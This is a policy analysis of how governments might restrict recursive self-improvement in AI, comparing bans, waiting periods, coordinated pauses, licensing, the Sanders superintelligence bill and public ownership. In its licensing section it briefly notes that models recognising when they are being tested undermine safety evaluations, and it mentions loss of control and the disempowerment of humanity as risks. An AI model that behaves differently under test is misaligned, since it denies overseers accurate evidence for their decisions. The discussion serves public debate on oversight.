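### A ban on recursive self-improvement

Congress could forbid American companies to carry out RSI, as Representative Ro Khanna of California demanded in September, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). A worldwide ban would require a treaty. Amodei himself calls full RSI "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The main difficulty is deciding where AI assistance ends and autonomous research begins, because developers already use AI in nearly every step of their research.

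| Possible rule | What developers could still do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| No AI may help with AI research | Write code and analyse results by hand | Also stops much safety research, and is very hard to enforce |
| A person must approve every experiment and training run | Let AI suggest ideas, write code and score results | Approval can become a formality |
| A new model must wait before it helps to build the next one | Use older models for research in the meantime | Does not limit how much each model improves |
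| No AI may build its successor without any human involvement | Automate everything except one human step | One employee pressing a button might satisfy it |

The value of a rule requiring human approval depends on the reviewer's workload. If AI agents propose 1,000 experiments a day and one researcher reviews them over eight hours, they have less than half a minute for each. A useful law would have to require that the person approving a training run understands it, and an inspector would have to test that by asking them questions about the run.

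Amodei prefers a waiting period, which he compares to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. He wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days and let a qualified agency extend it. Even if training took no time, a model could help build its successor only about four times a year with a 90-day wait, six times with a 60-day wait, and 26 times with the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* noted the gap between his recommendation and his company's practice, though Amodei said that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait.

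Andrew Yoon of the safety non-profit CivAI thinks even the longer period is too short. He said nothing in the proposal would keep progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Anthropic finished three internal models between July and October, a rate of roughly nine a year. A 60-day wait would therefore slow the company somewhat, but progress could still accelerate if each model improved more than the last.

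Enforcing any of these rules would require inspectors inside the companies. An outsider can estimate how many chips a data centre has and how much electricity it draws, but cannot tell whether the company is using them to serve customers or to design the next model. An inspector with access to internal records could see which model ran an experiment, who approved it and when, but would still have trouble with a company that moved the work to another country or kept a second set of records.

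Coxon has endorsed this option more clearly than any other. Others had called for much the same thing the day before he spoke to AFP. In the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, called on Anthropic to stop pursuing recursive self-improvement and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too. Neither Aguirre nor Coxon has proposed exactly what such a law should prohibit.

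### A coordinated slowdown

In a coordinated slowdown, several developers agree to slow or pause together, with a way to check that each complies. It is the standard answer to a race in which nobody wants to stop alone. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the signatories of the employees' petition of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", included senior executives and asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. The petition is often described as a call for a coordinated slowdown, but a person could sign it while believing that the time to slow down had not come.

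Anthropic had set out its conditions for a pause in June. Axios called Anthropic the first leading developer to ask explicitly for a way to pause worldwide. Babu (2026) reported for Reuters that the company said a meaningful pause needs agreement among several well-funded frontier laboratories and rules on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it. Anthropic also argued, as in its scaling policy, that a company pausing alone would mostly hand the lead to someone else.

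That argument gained some support this autumn, when Google released four versions of Gemini 4 in about five weeks while Anthropic was delaying its next model. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if other companies and countries joined it. Amodei said in February that he was "absolutely in favor of trying" if other countries also slowed down. But these conditions give every company a reason to wait for the others. Both statements appear in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office.

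Antitrust law makes it risky for AI companies to agree among themselves to slow down. The law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, because cartels raise prices that way, and good intentions are a poor defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe structures, but the court rejected that defence. OpenAI and Anthropic could face a similar ruling if they privately agreed to delay their next models.

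Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" without government support. Congress could exempt safety agreements from antitrust law. It could also order the slowdown itself, and the companies would then be obeying a rule instead of making a deal. They are free to lobby together for such a rule.

Even a legal slowdown might have some of a cartel's effects. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would protect Anthropic from newcomers who cannot afford to comply. A law could reduce this problem by covering only developers at the frontier and exempting start-ups with modest models, but it would still protect whoever was ahead when it took effect. This drawback is a reason to let a public body set the pace instead of the companies that would benefit.

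The same article questions who would do the inspecting. It reports that METR, which Amodei named as a possible inspector, gets part of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also says Anthropic is paying another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years. METR has nonetheless published findings that were awkward for Anthropic. Still, a company should not choose its own inspectors. A government could easily assign them instead and charge every developer a fee.

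Coxon supports coordination too, and was more hopeful about it in September than about anything else.

### Licences and outside inspectors

Under a licensing system, a company would need permission before training or releasing a model, much as a drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. An agency would set the standards, inspectors would check that companies met them, and a company that couldn't show its model was safe would have to wait.

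Amodei has moved in this direction over the year. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that in June he called for mandatory testing for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. By the end of November he was also proposing risk assessments before companies train advanced models or use them internally, inspectors with the same access as an employee, and safety thresholds that a company must meet before going further. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and does not want compliance to protect companies from being sued.

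Anthropic's lobbyists had asked for much less. The company's draft federal bill, which leaked in October, would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model with dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards, if an independent evaluator's assessment supported the request. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to have become legal text. Zvi quotes his statement in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

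A licensing system would require a company to show that its model is safe enough, while Anthropic's draft would let the company go ahead unless the government persuaded a judge that the model was dangerous. When the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with a new model, the company would have to wait under a licensing system but could proceed under the draft. Coxon's demand for extraordinary confidence before anyone enters the endgame fits licensing better, though he has not proposed it.

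Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI agreed with much of Amodei's November essay but said that Anthropic "has to be judged on the basis of its actions". He noted that the leaked draft is the only federal bill Anthropic has promoted, and that it would also have overridden some state laws. This is the strongest reason to doubt the essay, and Anthropic could answer it by backing a bill that contains what Amodei described.

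Licensing could fail even if the applicant is sincere. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that scientists do not know how to reliably determine a model's future dangers, so companies might carry on as before "but now with a stamp of approval". Models that recognise when they are being tested make this problem worse. Zvi worries that a company willing to ignore the spirit of a required risk report could easily satisfy its wording. He also says inspectors have not received all the access the companies promised, partly because they want to protect trade secrets. A licensing agency would therefore need the power to refuse a model when the evidence is inadequate, without having to prove the model dangerous.

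Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, objected instead that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI and none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. Industries do capture their regulators, and politicians can misuse permits to reward friends. Courts, published reasons for decisions and fixed terms for senior officials reduce those dangers in other industries but don't remove them.

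The companies' main commitment to the US government so far is not legally binding. On 29 September, six executives, including Amodei, Musk and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Trump called the document "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it does not set up a common auditor or a standard testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor, and none of the four commitments limits how fast it may develop AI.

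### What the Sanders bill would do

Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced a much tougher bill on 3 September, five days before Coxon resigned. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill combines a permanent ban, a temporary pause and a licensing agency.

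Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill, set out its main provisions:

| Provision | Content |
|---|---|
| Permanent ban | No person or entity may develop or deploy artificial superintelligence |
| Temporary pause | Advanced AI development stops until a new federal regulator is running and has clear rules and a review process |
| New agency | A cabinet-level body monitors frontier systems, supervises the removal of dangerous capabilities and supervises the destruction of any superintelligence |
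| Penalties | Up to 20 years in prison for people, and the "corporate death penalty" for companies |
| Foreign policy | The United States seeks international agreements and uses measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere |

The definition of superintelligence is the weakest part. It covers any system with abilities that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level, and any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matches people is closer to artificial general intelligence, and the sponsors themselves refer to systems that "surpass" human intelligence in their press release.

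The wording could therefore cover models already on sale. Current models match or beat skilled people at many programming and mathematical tasks, though they do worse at open-ended ones. The new agency and the courts would have to decide whether that counts as a "broad range", and prison sentences would depend on their decision. The sponsors could fix this by listing specific tests or dangerous abilities.

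The summary doesn't mention RSI. The pause would halt it temporarily, and the agency could forbid it afterwards. But the permanent ban covers what a system can do, not how developers build it. Coxon wants to stop RSI before anyone finds out what it produces, so a bill that met his demands would need a separate clause on it.

### Public ownership and an international project

A government could also take over the work. The text of Senate bill S.2938 on congress.wiki mentions "potential nationalization" as one way to prevent or manage superintelligence if it seems likely to arise. The bill would set up a testing programme and require a federal plan for long-term oversight, but it would not nationalise anything itself.

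A national laboratory would have no shareholders or sales targets, and it would have no American rivals if the government also banned private work at the frontier. The president or an agency would decide what to train, while Congress would control the budget and its committees would check on progress. Such a laboratory would address Coxon's complaint about for-profit companies, but it would not end the race with other countries. If the programme were secret, it might also tell the public less than Anthropic now tells its investors.

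It would also put a very powerful technology in the hands of whoever runs the government. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 gives some idea of what that could mean. The Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In late February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the department moved to label it a supply-chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that might let an enemy sabotage American systems.

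Anthropic sued, and the early rulings were mixed. In March, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation while it considered a separate challenge.

The Pentagon had a serious argument, which Coxon also makes about private power. Amodei, unlike elected officials, does not answer to voters, so it is odd for him to decide how the armed forces may use a lawful tool. But the dispute reached a judge only because Anthropic was separate from the government and could refuse. If the director of a national laboratory objected to the same uses, he or she could resign or be dismissed, and the work would continue. Anyone who wants public ownership in order to make AI safer has to explain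 who could refuse the government once it owns the technology.

An international project could spread that power. Governments have run joint laboratories before, such as CERN, the physics centre near Geneva, whose member states share its costs and decisions. The members of a superintelligence project would have to agree on who gets to use the results, and they would have to stop anyone else from building a rival system. The project would represent more of the people at risk than any national plan could, but it is the option least likely to exist by the end of 2027, because the United States and China would have to trust each other with the most valuable technology either has.

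Coxon has not endorsed public ownership, even though he compared the companies unfavourably with the Manhattan Project in September.

### Whether restraint would help China

Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he fears authoritarian states. In his latest essay, he estimated that American models are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. By that estimate, Anthropic lost between an eighth and a quarter of that lead when it delayed for six weeks, and an American pause of a year could use up all of it.

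That calculation assumes that Chinese developers would keep advancing at the same speed with no American models ahead of them. They might slow down, because some of their progress comes from training on the outputs of American models, and catching up is easier than going first. Zvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei suggests and doubts that China would push the frontier very far by itself. The United States can also lengthen its lead without speeding up. Amodei wants tighter limits on the sale of advanced chips to China and better protection against the theft of models, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* explains.

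So the objection is much stronger against a long American pause than against a delay of several months. It is also weaker for someone who expects that nobody will be able to control superintelligence, because a Chinese company would then gain nothing by winning the race.

Neither the US nor the Chinese government has shown much interest in slowing down. Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and China dismissed it as coming from a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Amodei notes that the White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline would not limit AI development, though countries can later build on one to reach an agreement with inspections.

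### Fortune's complaint about Coxon

Two days after Coxon resigned, Forlini (2026) complained in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030* that he had suggested no new legislation, named no project to shut down and produced no documents. She was nearly right that he offered no remedy, since his thread mentioned a temporary ban on capability gains only in passing, as something that stopping a global race might require.

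By November he was calling more clearly for political action to ban RSI and slow development, with international coordination. In the thread he asked researchers to consider calling for different conditions, but he hasn't told all of them to resign, and he later had doubts about his own resignation. A reader who agrees with him can ask a legislator to support a ban.

Forlini's request for documents is harder to meet, because Coxon says he saw no lapse at Anthropic. Evidence of misconduct would help a regulator punish a company, but legislators can forbid a dangerous activity in advance without it. For that they need a definition of RSI, a body to enforce the ban and a decision about models that already exist. Coxon has supplied none of these, though as a former pretraining researcher he is well placed to help with the definition.

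### Where governments and voters stood in early December

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. The Sanders bill will lapse when the present Congress ends, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The news site Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026), judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely but would still need Trump's signature. Without it, supporters would need a two-thirds vote in both houses.

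Some ideas have support beyond the left of the Democratic Party. Josh Gottheimer, a centrist Democrat from New Jersey, backed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). That phrase could cover anything from incident reports to licences. A majority will be much easier to find for mandatory testing than for a permanent ban.

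The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can act without Congress. CBS News reported in October that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations, and Axios reported later that month that it was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents and safeguards. If the companies misled customers about safety, the agency could force them to change their practices. But its power covers unfair or deceptive conduct, so it is poorly suited to deciding how fast an honest company may develop AI.

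Britain has proposed the broadest international plan. On 30 November, the Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand*, in which Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027 and wants its members to adopt a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The plan's main attraction is that the G20 includes both the United States and China. But the group works by consensus and its declarations are not binding, so the compact is more likely to produce shared principles than a ban on RSI.

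Polls taken before this year's incidents showed wide support for caution in the United States. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superhuman AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. About 64 per cent said either that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that they should never build it. That figure combines people who would accept superhuman AI one day with people who never would. Only 5 per cent favoured fast development with little regulation.

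In spring 2025, Gallup asked more than 3,000 American adults a milder question, and 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development. Neither question was about RSI, and people often support a general slowdown more readily than a specific law with specific drawbacks.
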